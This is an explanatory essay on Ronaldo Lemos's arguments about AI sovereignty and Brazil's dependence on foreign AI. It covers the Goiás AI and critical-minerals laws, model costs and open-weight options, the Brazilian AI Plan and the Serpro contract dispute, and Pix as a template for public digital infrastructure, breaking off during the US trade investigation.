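# Ronaldo Lemos on AI sovereignty and the Global South

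## Who Ronaldo Lemos is and his argument about dependence on foreign AI

Ronaldo Lemos (born 1976) is a Brazilian technology lawyer and a weekly columnist for Folha de S.Paulo, a leading Brazilian newspaper. He founded the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) and is now its chief scientist. He has spent much of his career writing laws, the best known of which is the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on the rights and responsibilities of internet users. Lemos began working on it with the Ministry of Justice in 2007, helped design an open online consultation, and drafted the first version of the bill from comments submitted in 2009 and 2010. In 2025 he led the drafting of an AI law for Goiás, a state in central Brazil, and proposed another for the state on critical minerals.

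Lemos has also taught at Columbia University and at Tsinghua University's Schwarzman College, and he often compares American and Chinese approaches. Since 2020 he has sat on Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. He is also a partner at Rennó Penteado, a law firm that specialises in technology, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Ronaldo Lemos*. These last two roles don't refute his arguments, but readers may want to weigh his seat on the board, because Meta is one of the foreign companies that a Brazilian sovereignty policy would have to deal with.

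Brazil's federal AI bill, PL 2338/2023, is separate from the Goiás AI law and is built on co-regulation and supervised test environments. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025), who defend the bill, treat the Goiás law as its deregulatory opposite.

### What AI sovereignty means

AI sovereignty is a country's ability to make its own decisions about the AI it builds, buys, runs and regulates. A ministry that rents a foreign model but could move to another supplier within a month has more of it than a ministry whose records and staff training are all built around one vendor. The second ministry is locked in, because leaving would cost too much.

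The Brazilian legal scholar Luca Belli (2024) names eight "key AI sovereignty enablers": data governance, algorithmic governance, computing capacity, meaningful connectivity, reliable electricity, a digitally literate population, cybersecurity, and a suitable regulatory framework. Regulation is only one of the eight, so a country could pass an excellent AI law and still depend on others for nearly everything the law covers. Belli thinks most countries are in that position, especially in the Global South (a loose name for the developing countries of Latin America, Africa and Asia). He wants governments to overcome this dependence while avoiding protectionism and continuing to cooperate.

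Lemos uses the term "sovereignty" differently from Belli. He never uses it in his fullest remarks on AI and the developing world, an interview for the Rockefeller Foundation that apparently dates from August 2023. There he talks about "multiplicity", meaning many ideas of intelligence and many ways of governing it. In a 2025 paper on mining, he uses "technological sovereignty" to mean control over a supply chain. Neither cultural plurality nor minerals is among Belli's eight enablers, so the two men overlap less than their shared theme suggests. Belli asks what a state needs in order to govern AI, while Lemos asks whose ideas the technology carries and, in the mining paper, who owns the most profitable stages of production.

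A digital sovereignty researcher interviewed in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 7* (2026) accepts that Brazil is dependent but says it is "not a complete digital colony", unlike some other countries in the Global South. The federal government also treats the extent of Brazil's dependence as an open question. In May 2026, a technical team at the science ministry (MCTI) published a discussion paper, *Soberania Digital no Brasil* (2026), on the diagnosis, the challenges and the possible paths.

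### The argument, premise by premise

The case that Brazil depends too much on foreign AI needs four premises: Brazil imports the valuable parts, it supplies the cheaper inputs, this exchange does harm, and policy can change it. Lemos mostly discusses the last two in his interview. He develops the first two in his mining paper, but only for minerals. Combining the two sources into one argument is a reconstruction, because the interview doesn't mention mining.

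In *Ronaldo Lemos on the Value of Divergent Approaches to Governing AI*, Lemos begins his discussion of harm with work. He expects job losses and falling wages to reach the developing world first, with workers in São Paulo, Nairobi, Maputo and Kerala losing out before those in New York or San Francisco. He also fears that AI will concentrate capital, "perhaps to unprecedented levels". He presents these as fears, without figures, and the interview doesn't explain why the developing world would be hit first. One reason may be that outsourced office work is cheap to move and perhaps cheap to automate, but the interview doesn't make that argument. Using this premise to argue for sovereignty is also complicated, because a Brazilian-owned model that replaced call-centre staff in São Paulo would put just as many people out of work. Brazilian ownership would change who collected the profit and whether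 Brazil could tax it.

The second harm Lemos describes is cultural. He uses the word "singularity", which usually refers to machines overtaking human intelligence, to mean one form of intelligence becoming the standard for everyone. His example is the indigenous nations of Brazil, whose various ideas of intelligence draw on nature as well as on people. He argues that if the world settles on a single kind of AI, it will neglect those other possibilities.

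Lemos says the public sector should write wise rules and provoke a broader response, but he cautions, "There's very little that nation-states can do alone." He thinks how institutions respond will decide who benefits. This conclusion is more modest than a call for a national AI industry, and it is also rather general. Rare earths offer a more detailed example of the trade he worries about.

Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. In *Assumindo a Liderança em Mineiras Críticos*, Lemos (2025) writes that Brazil has about 23% of the world's known reserves, second only to China, but until recently provided under 1% of the world's supply. China mined about 69% of the world's output in 2020 and has up to 98% of global refining and separation capacity. Brazil sometimes exports raw concentrate, and the expensive steps happen elsewhere. Lemos blames decades of erratic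 federal policy, which he contrasts with China's long-term industrial planning.

In AI, the same pattern would have Brazil supply data, electricity and minerals, and buy back models, cloud services and compute (the chips and data centres on which AI models are trained and run). The analogy holds for minerals and partly for electricity, but it is weaker for data. Exported ore is gone, whereas a Brazilian hospital that shares its records with a foreign company still has them and can use them to train its own model. By sharing data, Brazil would lose control and bargaining power, and a country can recover from that more easily than from using up its minerals.

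### Four different risks

"Dependence" covers at least four risks, and they call for different remedies.

Loss of access is the most dramatic of these, and there was a real case in 2026. In April the American company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and held it back from general release. Velho General's *Soberania Cognitiva* (2026), an opinion piece published that month, reported that twelve companies had access, all of them American. The piece describes the episode as part of a pattern in which Washington has used a series of legal instruments over about a decade to keep the data, hardware and trained parameters of AI systems under US jurisdiction. It says Brazil has no part in the bargaining between the government and the companies. By June, according to a newsletter digest by Wilher (2026), which is a weak source, Anthropic was offering Mythos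 for critical infrastructure in 15 countries, and Brazil was not among them.

This is decent evidence that the access risk exists, but poor evidence that it is general. Brazilians did not lose the AI they were already using. Anthropic had opened its ordinary Claude service to consumers and businesses in Brazil when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was its most powerful model. *Anthropic lança Claude Fable 5.1 e Claude Mythos 5.1* describes a later pair of releases that followed the same split, as one model with different safeguards, with Fable open to the public and Mythos limited to selected groups. In April nearly every American company was shut out as well, so nationality can't be the whole explanation. The list of 15 countries is more worrying, because there nationality does appear to decide who gets access. A country outside the list misses a head start over attackers in finding security holes in its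 own banks and power grid, which is serious for a central bank but hardly matters for a school or a small business.

Both Lemos texts predate Mythos. His worry about a single standard is related, but it concerns a model that reaches everyone, and Mythos reached almost no one.

Price is a separate risk, although the same notice about Fable 5.1 puts the new version about 25% below its predecessor on common tasks. Cheap services can still produce lock-in, and providers could raise prices once customers have given up the alternatives. But Brazil's own taxes are part of what makes local computing expensive. Kaufman (2025), in *Soberania digital do Brasil em risco*, reports that taxes on IT equipment can reach 60%, that the equipment lasts only five to seven years, and that it can make up as much as 75% of total costs. In the worst case, where both maximums apply and the 60% is charged on the pre-tax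 price and included in the 75%, tax would be 37.5% of the equipment bill and about 28% of total costs.

A third risk is foreign jurisdiction over data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require American providers to hand over data they control, even when the servers are abroad. The researcher in the Institute of Network Cultures interview describes an organisation that handles information about oil. Its staff said they had a dedicated connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT, but they also mentioned that departments exchanged information, including strategic data, over Microsoft Teams. A Brazilian chatbot would not have protected that data. The remedy is procurement rules, encryption with keys held in Brazil, and perhaps a different office suite.

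The risk Lemos cares about most in the interview is cultural misrepresentation. Cheaper chips or a server in Brazil would not reduce this risk, and national ownership might not either. A model built in São Paulo and trained mostly on newspapers and court rulings in Portuguese could misrepresent the ideas of the Yanomami about as badly as one built in California. Lemos asks for a multiplicity of ideas about intelligence. If each country had one national champion, the world would have several standards, but each country would still have only one. His premise supports having many models and giving the communities they describe a say. It supports sovereignty only so far as sovereignty leads to those things.

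### Data centres on Brazilian soil

Investment in data centres could make Brazil one of the world's hubs for training AI, according to *A corrida do Brasil por poder computacional* (2026), the cover story of the magazine of CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee. Who owns the data centres, who may use the machines and what the public gets in return for the tax breaks will determine whether this investment reduces Brazil's dependence on foreign AI.

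Kaufman notes that delay in transferring data matters less for AI workloads of this kind, which is why a company can put a data centre far from its customers, wherever power is plentiful. Building a centre in Brazil therefore does not ensure that it serves Brazilians. If a foreign company owns it and runs its own training jobs there, Brazil has exported electricity in the form of computation. Brazil would gain construction work, some permanent jobs and local taxes, minus any the government has waived. Velho General objects to tax relief for data centres that foreign companies build.

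Kaufman's figures complicate that objection. With equipment taxes near 60%, Brazilian builders need relief at least as much as foreign ones, and a tax cut open to both could lower the price of domestic compute. The conditions attached to the relief matter more. Brazil gains some sovereignty if operators must reserve part of their capacity for local universities and companies at a price they can pay. Without such a condition, it is giving up revenue to host somebody else's machines. Either way, the jurisdiction risk would remain wherever the operator is an American company, because the CLOUD Act applies to the provider regardless of where its data center is.

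### The Goiás minerals law

Lemos's most concrete proposal for a new institution concerns mining. In the 2025 paper he proposes, in the first person, that Goiás create a state authority for critical minerals, with a dedicated fund and special zones. Goiás has deposits of these minerals. The paper describes the Serra Verde mine at Minaçu, which began extraction in 2024, as the first operation outside Asia to produce a concentrate with four essential rare earths on a commercial scale. A US fund controls the mining company.

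The state assembly passed the bill by 22 votes to none on 27 August 2025, holding both floor votes within ten minutes, according to O Popular's *Prioridade a minerais críticos é aprovada de forma unânime por deputados*. The governor signed it the same day. This was an odd way for Lemos to get a law, given that he was behind the Marco Civil's long public consultation, but the assembly and the governor chose the pace.

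Estado de Goiás' *Lei Nº 23.597, de 27 de agosto de 2025* (2025) contains all three of his instruments. The authority, AMIC/GO, coordinates state policy from research through refining to sale, and is the single point of contact for companies and foreign governments. The governor designates special zones in areas with proven potential, after the authority deliberates on technical studies. Projects there get priority in environmental licensing and infrastructure spending, and may receive tax and credit benefits. The fund draws on the state budget, company contributions, royalties, partnerships and donations. It can pay for research, transport and energy links, refining plants, training, environmental recovery, and social projects in mining communities.

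The authority is weaker than the one Lemos had in mind, though. He wanted a body with administrative, financial and technical autonomy that would plan, regulate and inspect. The statute creates a committee of the executive, chaired by the governor, with ten senior officials as permanent members and up to three more of the governor's choosing. Academics and companies may attend without a vote. Lemos also wanted the authority to manage the fund, but the law attaches the fund to the government's general secretariat and gives the authority the job of setting priorities for the money. Lemos complains that policy in Brazil drifts because nobody holds a long-term mandate, and a committee of serving officials has the same weakness because its members change with the government.

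The minutes of AMIC/GO (2026) record an extraordinary session on 28 May 2026, which the secretary-general of government chaired because the governor was absent. Eleven days later, a new governor issued detailed rules on the authority, the zones and the fund in Estado de Goiás' *Decreto Nº 10.921, de 8 de junho de 2026* (2026).

The law does not mention AI. Lemos opens his paper by linking rare earths to technological sovereignty, and lists their uses as smartphones, computers, wind turbines, electric vehicles, medical equipment and defence systems. The list includes computers but not AI, so the connection to AI is easy to make but indirect. Getting from a clay deposit in Minaçu to a trained language model takes refineries, component makers, chip factories and data centres, and Brazil is short of most of them. Brazil could use its minerals to bargain, but having them would not give it AI models.

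In March 2026 the governor of Goiás was due to sign a memorandum on critical minerals with the Trump administration, ahead of any federal agreement, according to O Popular's *Caiado se adianta a governo federal*. The terms were still unclear, but the announced aims included developing processing and manufacturing. Lemos defends state action by arguing that the constitution lets states legislate where the federal government hasn't, and he hopes a national policy will develop from what the states do. The risk is that each state will strike its own deal with a much larger partner, weakening the country's bargaining position.

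### Is interdependence good enough?

The obvious objection is that no middle-income country can build the whole chain, and that trying would waste money better spent on using AI well. Brazil's president, Lula, seems to agree with the first point. In August 2026 he said that the country was ready for the AI era but would not compete with the United States or China, according to *Lula defende soberania digital e diz que Brasil está pronto* (Abrão, 2026).

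One of the better figures for objectors comes from Lemos's own paper, which cites estimates that rare-earth oxide prices would have to double before separation plants outside China could cover their costs. That is the cost of independence at one stage of one supply chain, and most stages of the AI supply chain are harder. Lemos answers that the fund could use public money to subsidise a separation plant that private investors would not build alone. The subsidy makes sense if it insures Brazil against being cut off by a supplier, or if the plant's costs fall as its operators gain experience. Otherwise, taxpayers in Goiás pay for an expensive plant indefinitely.

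Lemos doesn't defend self-sufficiency. The mining paper seeks foreign investors and presents Brazil as a reliable supplier for countries that want an alternative to China, and in the interview he doubts that states can do much alone. His position is closer to interdependence on better terms, and read that way, the objection mostly doesn't apply to him. The harder challenge comes from people who share his aims. Carolina Rossini, a professor of practice at the University of Massachusetts, argued in Folha in August 2026 that models whose trained parameters anyone can download give countries more autonomy than closed ones, but that lasting independence also needs auditable systems and wider access to computing. UMass (2026) summarises her argument as a warning against replacing dependence on one foreign provider with dependence on another. Goiás would be doing this if it sold its ore to Washington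 to avoid Beijing, as would a ministry that left an American model for a Chinese one.

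## Portuguese-language models, open models and the Brazilian AI Plan

Brazil could get a Portuguese-language model of its own in three ways. A Brazilian laboratory could train one from scratch. It could download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and continue training it on Portuguese text. Or it could rent a foreign model and adapt it through the supplier's interface with instructions, examples and its own documents.

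### What each route costs

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A mid-sized model with 70 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If a good AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, this takes about 4.4 million chip-hours, or about $9 million at $2 an hour. Continuing to train the same model on 100 billion tokens of Portuguese takes 150 times less computing, or about $60,000. Neither estimate includes salaries, failed runs or the work of gathering and cleaning text, which could easily cost more than $60,000.

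Renting a model costs almost nothing to start. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A ministry would pay about $9,000 to summarise a million documents, at 2,000 tokens read and 500 written for each, and about twice that with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

The cheaper routes give less control. A laboratory that trains a model from scratch chooses the training text and owns the result. One that continues training an open-weight model keeps its copy for good, but inherits whatever the original developer put in, usually without seeing the training data. One that rents access to a model depends on a supplier who can change the model, raise the price or close the account.

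The best-known Brazilian example of continued training is Sabiá, from the company Maritaca AI. In *Sabiá*, Pires, Abonizio and colleagues (2023) took two existing model families, GPT-J and LLaMA, and trained them further on Portuguese text, using 3% or less of the original training budget. Their best model, Sabiá-65B, did about as well on 14 Portuguese datasets as GPT-3.5-turbo, one of OpenAI's main models at the time. Some of the tests were written in Portuguese and others were translations. By comparing results on the two, the researchers found that most of the gain came from knowledge of the subject matter rather than a better grasp of the language.

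That finding supports Lemos's cultural argument, because it suggests that models trained mostly on English text were missing facts about Brazil as well as Portuguese idiom. But it is three years old, and general models have improved so much since then that the advantage may not have lasted. A Brazilian model also isn't necessarily open. Maritaca didn't release the weights of its 2024 successor models, Sabiá-2 and Sabiá-3, and instead sold access to them. Its customers deal with a company under Brazilian law, but they could still get locked in.

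### What the Goiás AI law requires

The Goiás AI law, whose drafting Lemos led, is the best guide to the route he favours. *Goiás Approves the 1st Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Act* (Lemos, 2025), a column published the day before the governor signed the law, presented it as an original model suited to the country's capacities and interests. The official record names the governor as author, so some clauses may not be Lemos's. But the law supports openness throughout, and article 3 promotes open AI that users can retrain and manage themselves, including the infrastructure. This fits continued training best, though it also allows for training from scratch, and it counts against renting.

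Under article 4 of Estado de Goiás' *Lei Complementar nº 205, de 19 de maio de 2025* (2025), the state government "shall give preference, in all public AI projects" to open software and open AI models, unless the agency in charge presents a technical justification. The stated reasons include competitiveness, security, auditability and the state's technological sovereignty. Under article 57, an agency that wants an exception must first submit it to the state's AI ethics and innovation council. The council only advises, so an agency that wants a closed American model can probably still use one if it writes the justification and waits for the council's review.

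The Goiás law defines autonomous agents and AI embedded in devices but not open models, which is a real gap. Open-source AI, in the strict sense, includes the code and often the information about the data that people need to study and change it, as well as downloadable weights. A model with public weights and secret training data could arguably satisfy article 4 without being much easier to audit. Carolina Rossini wants international standards for genuine openness, UMass reports, and Goiás could have written one into its own procurement rules.

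Other parts of the law restrict scrutiny. Article 7 limits audits to those that are "absolutely necessary", and article 2 forbids public authorities from presuming that lawful technologies still in development are risky. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida have some grounds for calling the law deregulatory. But it does require human oversight and independent audits for autonomous agents outside the state's test environment, and it gives people a right to the facts behind automated decisions that significantly affect them, though not to the system's underlying logic.

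Article 75 amends the state's education law to require that compulsory subjects, especially mathematics, science, computing and the humanities, include basic notions of AI. Article 62 also obliges the education department to run a programme called IA nas Escolas (AI in Schools) and publish its results every year. But article 61 lists teacher training, free materials and equipped classrooms among the things the government "may" do, so a school could have to teach AI without anyone trained to teach it.

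Under article 69, the energy clause, AI infrastructure similarly "must prioritise" renewable sources, above all biomethane, a gas refined from rotting organic waste. Article 70 lets the government offer tax breaks to companies that can show they run mainly on biomethane. The law sets no minimum share of renewable power. Its biomethane provisions look at least as much like farm policy as climate policy, since one of their stated aims is to raise the value of the local production chain.

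Article 77 makes all this spending, including the money for a new public computing centre, subject to the available budget. *Inovação tecnológica em Goiás*, an academic analysis of the law, finds that it still lacks concrete instruments for carrying out and evaluating the policy. That seems right, although the law sets some reporting duties.

#### Who had a say

Like the minerals law, this one passed quickly. Costa (2026) reports in *Candidato à Presidência, Caiado transformou Goiás em laboratório de leis* that the Goiás assembly approved it within 48 hours and without debate, and describes it as one of two bills of interest to Google and Amazon. The open-source preference has no obvious benefit for either company's closed models, but the companies might benefit from the incentives for data centres, including the tax and credit benefits that article 24 offers to centres that train AI.

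The law itself requires the government to consult the public later, before it issues rules for the schools programme, and to hold a public hearing on the whole policy after four years, in 2029. Article 76 also bans official commissions on AI legislation whose members all come from one profession, "such as those formed only by lawyers". The ban is probably a response to the federal AI bill, which grew out of a commission of jurists.

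In October 2025 the governor named members of the advisory council by decree (Estado de Goiás, 2025). Fabro Steibel has a full seat as an AI specialist and Celina Bottino is an alternate. Both come from ITS Rio, so people close to the law's drafter now help supervise how agencies apply it. The law gave the council 90 days, until 17 August 2025, to approve its internal rules. If the October names were its first members, that deadline passed two months before the council could meet.

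### Running a Chinese model at home

The leading open models perform well enough to make a preference for them worthwhile. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each leading open-weight model lags by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the open-weight leader was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the closed leader. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score about 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

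The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag has grown daily since then and will keep growing until a better open model appears. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Both indexes compare released models, and companies may have stronger unreleased ones. Neither index measures how well a model answers questions about Brazilian tax law or interprets what a patient from rural Maranhão says.

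A delay of three or four months matters little to a tax office that takes two years to buy software, but it matters more for cyber defence.

Downloading Kimi would largely remove one of the four risks of dependence, the loss of access, at least for that version, because nobody can recall a file from a Brazilian server. Moonshot could still keep its next model closed, and Brazil would still need foreign chips to run the one it has.

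No supplier can raise the price of weights that a ministry already holds, but running them takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. At one byte each, they fill 3 terabytes, so one copy would need at least 38 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressing the parameters to half a byte each would reduce that to at least 19. Neither count includes the memory that the model uses while it runs. Brazil's equipment taxes would add to the cost. A much smaller open model would be the sensible choice for most public services, but it would trail the frontier by more than 93 days.

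Foreign jurisdiction over data remains a problem unless both the machines and their operator are Brazilian. A ministry that runs Kimi, a Chinese model, on an American company's cloud in São Paulo is still exposed to the US CLOUD Act. If it uses the interface provided by Kimi's developer, Moonshot, its data goes to a Chinese company.

Downloading a model does little by itself to reduce the risk of cultural misrepresentation. Chinese developers train their models to satisfy Chinese rules on political content, and the models' information about Brazil comes mainly from whatever text the developers happened to collect. The download does come with permission to change the model, which Maritaca's researchers used. But somebody has to do that work, and there may be little text available for indigenous languages and ideas.

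### The Brazilian AI Plan

The federal government plans to fund such work through the Brazilian AI Plan (PBIA), which covers 2024 to 2028 and totals about R$23 billion. The plan aims to develop advanced Portuguese-language models with national data that reflect Brazil's cultural, social and linguistic diversity (Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia, *IA para o Bem de Todos*, 2024). It also aims for a supercomputer among the five most powerful in the world. The July 2024 version divides the money between quick projects and five longer-term axes.

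| Part of the plan | R$ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate-impact projects | 0.44 | 2% |
| 1. Infrastructure and AI development | 5.79 | 25% |
| 2. Education and training | 1.15 | 5% |
| 3. Public services | 1.76 | 8% |
| 4. Business innovation | 13.79 | 60% |
| 5. Regulation and governance | 0.10 | under 1% |

Business innovation is so large because of action 48, "AI solutions for the missions of the NIB", which has R$9.1 billion in the budget on gov.br. The NIB (Nova Indústria Brasil) is the federal industrial policy, so this money is for using AI in industry. The action takes up about 40% of the whole plan, leaving R$13.9 billion for everything else. Compute and models fall mainly under the first axis, which has R$5.79 billion, about 64% of the amount for action 48, and that has to cover much more than one supercomputer.

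The budget also shows how much of each action's funding is non-repayable money from the FNDCT, the main federal science fund. Action 48 gets none. Actions 44 to 49 total R$10.4 billion, of which R$443 million, or about 4%, is non-repayable FNDCT money. My guess is that much of the rest is credit, which companies take up only if they see a return. The headline figure of R$23 billion may therefore overstate what the state has committed to spend.

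For compute and models, though, R$5.79 billion is a lot of money. The 70-billion-parameter model costed above would take about R$50 million in chip time, under 1% of the first axis's budget. Brazil can afford to train a model of that size from scratch several times over, but not to keep pace with the American and Chinese leaders, even with a top-five supercomputer. The ranking also changes, so a machine that would have placed fifth in 2024 could be well down the list by the time it starts running.

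Lemos's opinion of the plan itself is hard to find. In June 2024, a few weeks before the government presented it, Lemos (2024) wrote in Folha that the United States and China controlled about 80% of the infrastructure that AI needs. He compared this with 1953, when only the United States and the Soviet Union had mastered nuclear technology and President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, a programme to share its civilian uses. If the 80% figure is roughly right, one Brazilian supercomputer would barely change the balance, though it might be useful to Brazilian researchers.

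### Delivery by late 2026

Nóbrega (2026) reports in *Lula cobra pressa na IA, mas Redata ainda espera o Senado* that President Lula was still asking for a definitive AI strategy two years after the launch of the plan that was supposed to be that strategy. Redata, a bill for the data-centre industry, was waiting for a Senate vote at the time.

The Senate began its own evaluation of national AI policy in December 2025. Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) covers both the Brazilian AI Plan and an older federal AI strategy. The rapporteur, Senator Marcos Pontes, was science minister when the ministry published that strategy in 2021, so he is partly reviewing his own work. The work plan sets out what the senators would examine and contains no findings on delivery. The senators most need to establish how much money the treasury has actually paid out and how far the supercomputer has progressed.

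Queiroz (2026), in *Governo já opera mais de 300 sistemas de IA*, reports that in November 2026 the public management minister, Esther Dweck, counted more than 300 AI systems in use across 78 federal bodies and another 600 in development. The government was using these systems before it had finished a general policy for governing them, and it admitted that it did not know all of its own databases. The figures don't show how many of the systems run on Brazilian or open models.

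A contract at Serpro, the federal data-processing company, illustrates how hard it is to buy sovereignty. Serpro held a public call for a partner to build a national "sovereign AI" platform. MeetKai Brasil, whose parent company is American, won with 475 points. WideLabs, the Brazilian company behind the Amazônia IA model, came second with 449 and complained to the federal audit court, the TCU. Queiroz (2026), in *TCU libera acordo do Serpro com a MeetKai para IA soberana*, reports that the court's auditors found possible irregularities in 75 of MeetKai's 85 points for technical capacity. Some of the supporting certificates, for example, belonged to the American parent. The margin was 26 points, so losing just over a third of the disputed points would have reversed the result.

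The court suspended the deal in September. On 2 December 2026 it let the deal go ahead because it saw no risk of irreversible harm at this stage, but it has not cleared the selection. Serpro will supply the data centres and MeetKai will build the language models. The auditors still want to know how far the platform would depend on foreign models and whether the CLOUD Act would apply to it. Serpro can't sell the service until it has approved a business plan that lists all third-party licences and validates the sovereignty controls. It would have been better to settle those questions before choosing the winner.

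The expected revenue is R$31.4 million over five years, which is tiny compared with the R$23 billion plan. But the case shows that a government can be unsure who controls the model even when it owns the machines, keeps the data in the country and calls the product sovereign.

### Does Brazil need its own model?

Some people who want digital sovereignty think a national model is the wrong way to achieve it. Arcuri (2026), in *Como ter soberania digital sem uma IA nacional?*, proposes ontologies as a way to give Brazil some autonomy. An ontology is a formal description, usable by software, of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. A benefits agency, for instance, could write down what counts as a household, an income and a dependant, and how the three determine a payment. If the agency owns that description, along with its data and its tests, it can switch models without rebuilding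 the service.

This is a good, cheap way to address lock-in. It probably helps a typical ministry more than a Portuguese model that is a year behind.

Swapping suppliers doesn't help much if every good model is foreign and the suppliers withdraw together, or if the available models share the same blind spots about Brazil. An ontology can give a model the legal definition of a household, but it can't easily supply the background knowledge that Sabiá gained from Portuguese text. A country that only swaps suppliers also won't learn how to train or inspect a model. Those skills take years to build, and Brazil couldn't buy them quickly in an emergency.

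The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a downloaded model can be one of the models that an agency swaps in. An agency could rent a model for ordinary work and keep an open one on Brazilian machines in case the supplier cuts off access. The open model could be trained further in Portuguese and tested regularly on the same tasks. Training a model from scratch is harder to justify by the quality of the result. Better reasons are to teach people how to build models and to have at least one whose training data Brazilians can inspect in full, and a mid-sized model would be enough for both.

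## Pix and the case for public digital infrastructure in AI

Brazil's central bank launched Pix, an instant payment system, in November 2020 and still operates it. Some people would like Brazil to organise AI the same way. Policy specialists class Pix as digital public infrastructure (DPI), meaning shared digital systems, such as those for identity or payments, that run under public rules and are open to many providers. The term spread during India's G20 presidency in 2023.

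ITS Rio's report *Infraestruturas Digitais Públicas* (Benelli, Bottino et al., April 2024) collects eight definitions of digital public infrastructure (DPI) and finds that its most common uses are identity, payments and data sharing. Lemos isn't listed in the credits, so the report's views are the institute's.

DPI differs from a state-owned company, which competes with other sellers. Caixa, a federal bank, competes with private banks for customers, while Pix carries payments for all of them. An opinion article in Correio Braziliense (2026) defends Pix on this ground. A private platform can be as convenient as DPI, but its owner writes the rules and decides who may connect. Open-source software is code that anyone may reuse, even if nobody is running it, whereas Pix is a running service that institutions need the central bank's permission to join. Benelli and colleagues point out that only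 some DPI is open source, and they quote a definition of "digital public goods" that includes open AI models. A model that anyone can download might therefore qualify as a digital public good, but it becomes infrastructure only when somebody runs it for others.

### How a Pix payment works

Suppose Ana owes a baker R$50. The baker has registered a phone number as a Pix key, an alias for a bank account. Ana types the number into her own bank's app, and her bank looks it up in a directory run by the central bank, which returns the baker's name and account details. Ana checks the name and confirms. Her bank sends the order to the central bank's settlement system, which passes it to the baker's bank to accept. The central bank then moves R$50 between the accounts that the two banks hold with it, and the banks update their customers' balances. This takes seconds, at any hour. Because the money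 has already moved, neither bank has to wait for the other to pay, but stolen money is also hard to recover.

Ana pays nothing because Pix is free for individuals, but the baker's bank may charge the bakery a fee. Banks pay the central bank almost nothing. In *Pix Is More than Just a Payment Revolution*, Lemos (2020) put the price at R$0.01 for every ten transactions. The two older kinds of bank transfer cost R$5 to R$15 and didn't work at weekends.

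### Why it spread

Pix reached 114 million users, or 67% of Brazilian adults, in a year. By early 2025, more than 160 million individuals and about 19 million businesses had registered, according to Stan (2026) in *Brazil's Pix becomes a trade flashpoint with the US*. In 2025 it moved about R$35 trillion, a third more than the year before, in nearly 80 billion transactions. That averages about R$440 a payment, but most payments are much smaller.

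Benelli and colleagues say Pix succeeded mainly because the central bank made all the large banks take part and because it both ran the system and wrote the rules. Common technical interfaces also helped by letting companies build new services on Pix without waiting for changes to its core. The industry association Zetta (2025) also credits this capacity for innovation, along with Pix's presence throughout the financial system.

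Compulsion was probably the most important of these. A payment system is useless to Ana if the baker's bank hasn't joined, and a bank that was charging R$15 for a transfer had little reason to join first. Most participating institutions may well have joined voluntarily, as the Brazilian government now stresses, but a few large banks serve a great many of the customers.

### Lemos on Pix and China

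Lemos wrote his column before Pix launched. He praised Pix as an open platform on which the central bank set standards for the industry, and he approved of the working groups through which the bank consulted the industry. He expected Pix to become a worldwide example of "how a State can create positive, large-scale technological development", and its later growth supports that prediction.

The China series of his television programme *Expresso Futuro* had already shown people paying by QR code with their phones. In the column he says that homeless people in China ask for money with a QR code on a sign, because passers-by no longer carry cash. He predicted that everything he had shown in the series would now happen in Brazil. In China, mobile payments reached the public through WeChat and Alipay, which belong to private companies, while in Brazil the central bank built Pix as a shared system.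 Brazilians got similar convenience without having to join one company's platform. The column doesn't discuss this difference in ownership.

Lemos also thought that Pix could become Brazil's digital identity system, with people scanning QR codes to sign documents or enrol their children in school. Gov.br, the federal portal for public services, took on much of that role instead. It had about 170 million registered users in 2025 and offers free digital signatures. This was probably safer, since Pix participants have since reported large leaks of Pix keys, which would have been worse if the keys had also served as identity documents.

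### From Pix to AI

The argument for applying the Pix model to AI has four premises:

1. The state set common rules and ran the shared part of the system.
2. Private firms competed on top of it.
3. Brazil gained control and low prices.
4. AI is enough like payments for the same arrangement to work.

Lemos's column supports the first premise and anticipates the second and third, but it doesn't mention AI. The public computing centre and the preference for open models in his Goiás AI law could be part of a shared system.

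In *The Political Economy of AI Starts in Brazil, Not Silicon Valley* (2026), Adriana Abdenur, co-president of the Global Fund for a New Economy, describes Pix as a cheap public alternative to private platforms and asks who will build and govern the equivalent in AI. She thinks Brazil can avoid both an unrealistic technological arms race and full dependence on foreign models. But she leaves open whether the Pix approach can extend to AI, which she says will depend on global structures as well as Brazil's own choices. She also warns that digital public infrastructure promoted as a "sovereign" alternative can leave developing countries relying on outside standards and providers.

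Good evidence supports the second premise. The Government of Brazil notes in its *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026) that Google Pay was once the largest payment initiator (a company that starts a payment from a customer's bank account) in Pix. Visa is also authorised to operate within the system. The third premise is more complicated, because Brazil's control of Pix has brought the country into conflict with the United States.

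### The US trade investigation

In July 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation of Brazil under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it judges unfair. The investigation covered six subjects, including ethanol, deforestation, and digital trade and electronic payments. In June 2026 USTR found that Brazil had put American payment companies at a disadvantage through policies "that favor its national champion" (USTR 2026).

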